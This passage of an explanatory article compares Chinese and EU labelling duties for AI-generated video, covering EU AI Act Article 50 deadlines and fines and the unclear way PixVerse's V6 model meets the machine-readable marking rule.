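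The realistic clip of the director on the mountain would therefore need a disclosure in the EU, even though the director agreed to it. It is less clear whether the clip of the invented flask would need one, because the flask resembles no existing object. The answer could change if the company sells the flask and the clip shows it surviving a fall that never happened.

| Who | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
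| Provider of the model | Visible notice and metadata | Mark that software can detect |
| Person or company that publishes the clip | Declares that it is generated | Discloses deepfakes, unless the use is personal |
| Platform that hosts it | Checks for labels and adds a notice | No separate duty under Article 50 |

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Under a deal that EU negotiators reached in May, providers of systems already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to introduce the machine-readable marks. V6 came out in March, so on that timetable its extension has just ended. The extension did not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes.

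The Act applies to companies outside the EU that offer their systems there. A large company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. PixVerse's public guides don't explain how V6 meets the marking duty, and a European customer could reasonably ask the company about this before signing a contract.

### Tracing a misused clip

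No specific case of V6 misuse appears in PixVerse's documents or its resellers' guides, but companies that sell access to the model have little reason to publicize one. Without a visible mark or a public detector, investigators might also be unable to trace a deceptive clip to V6.
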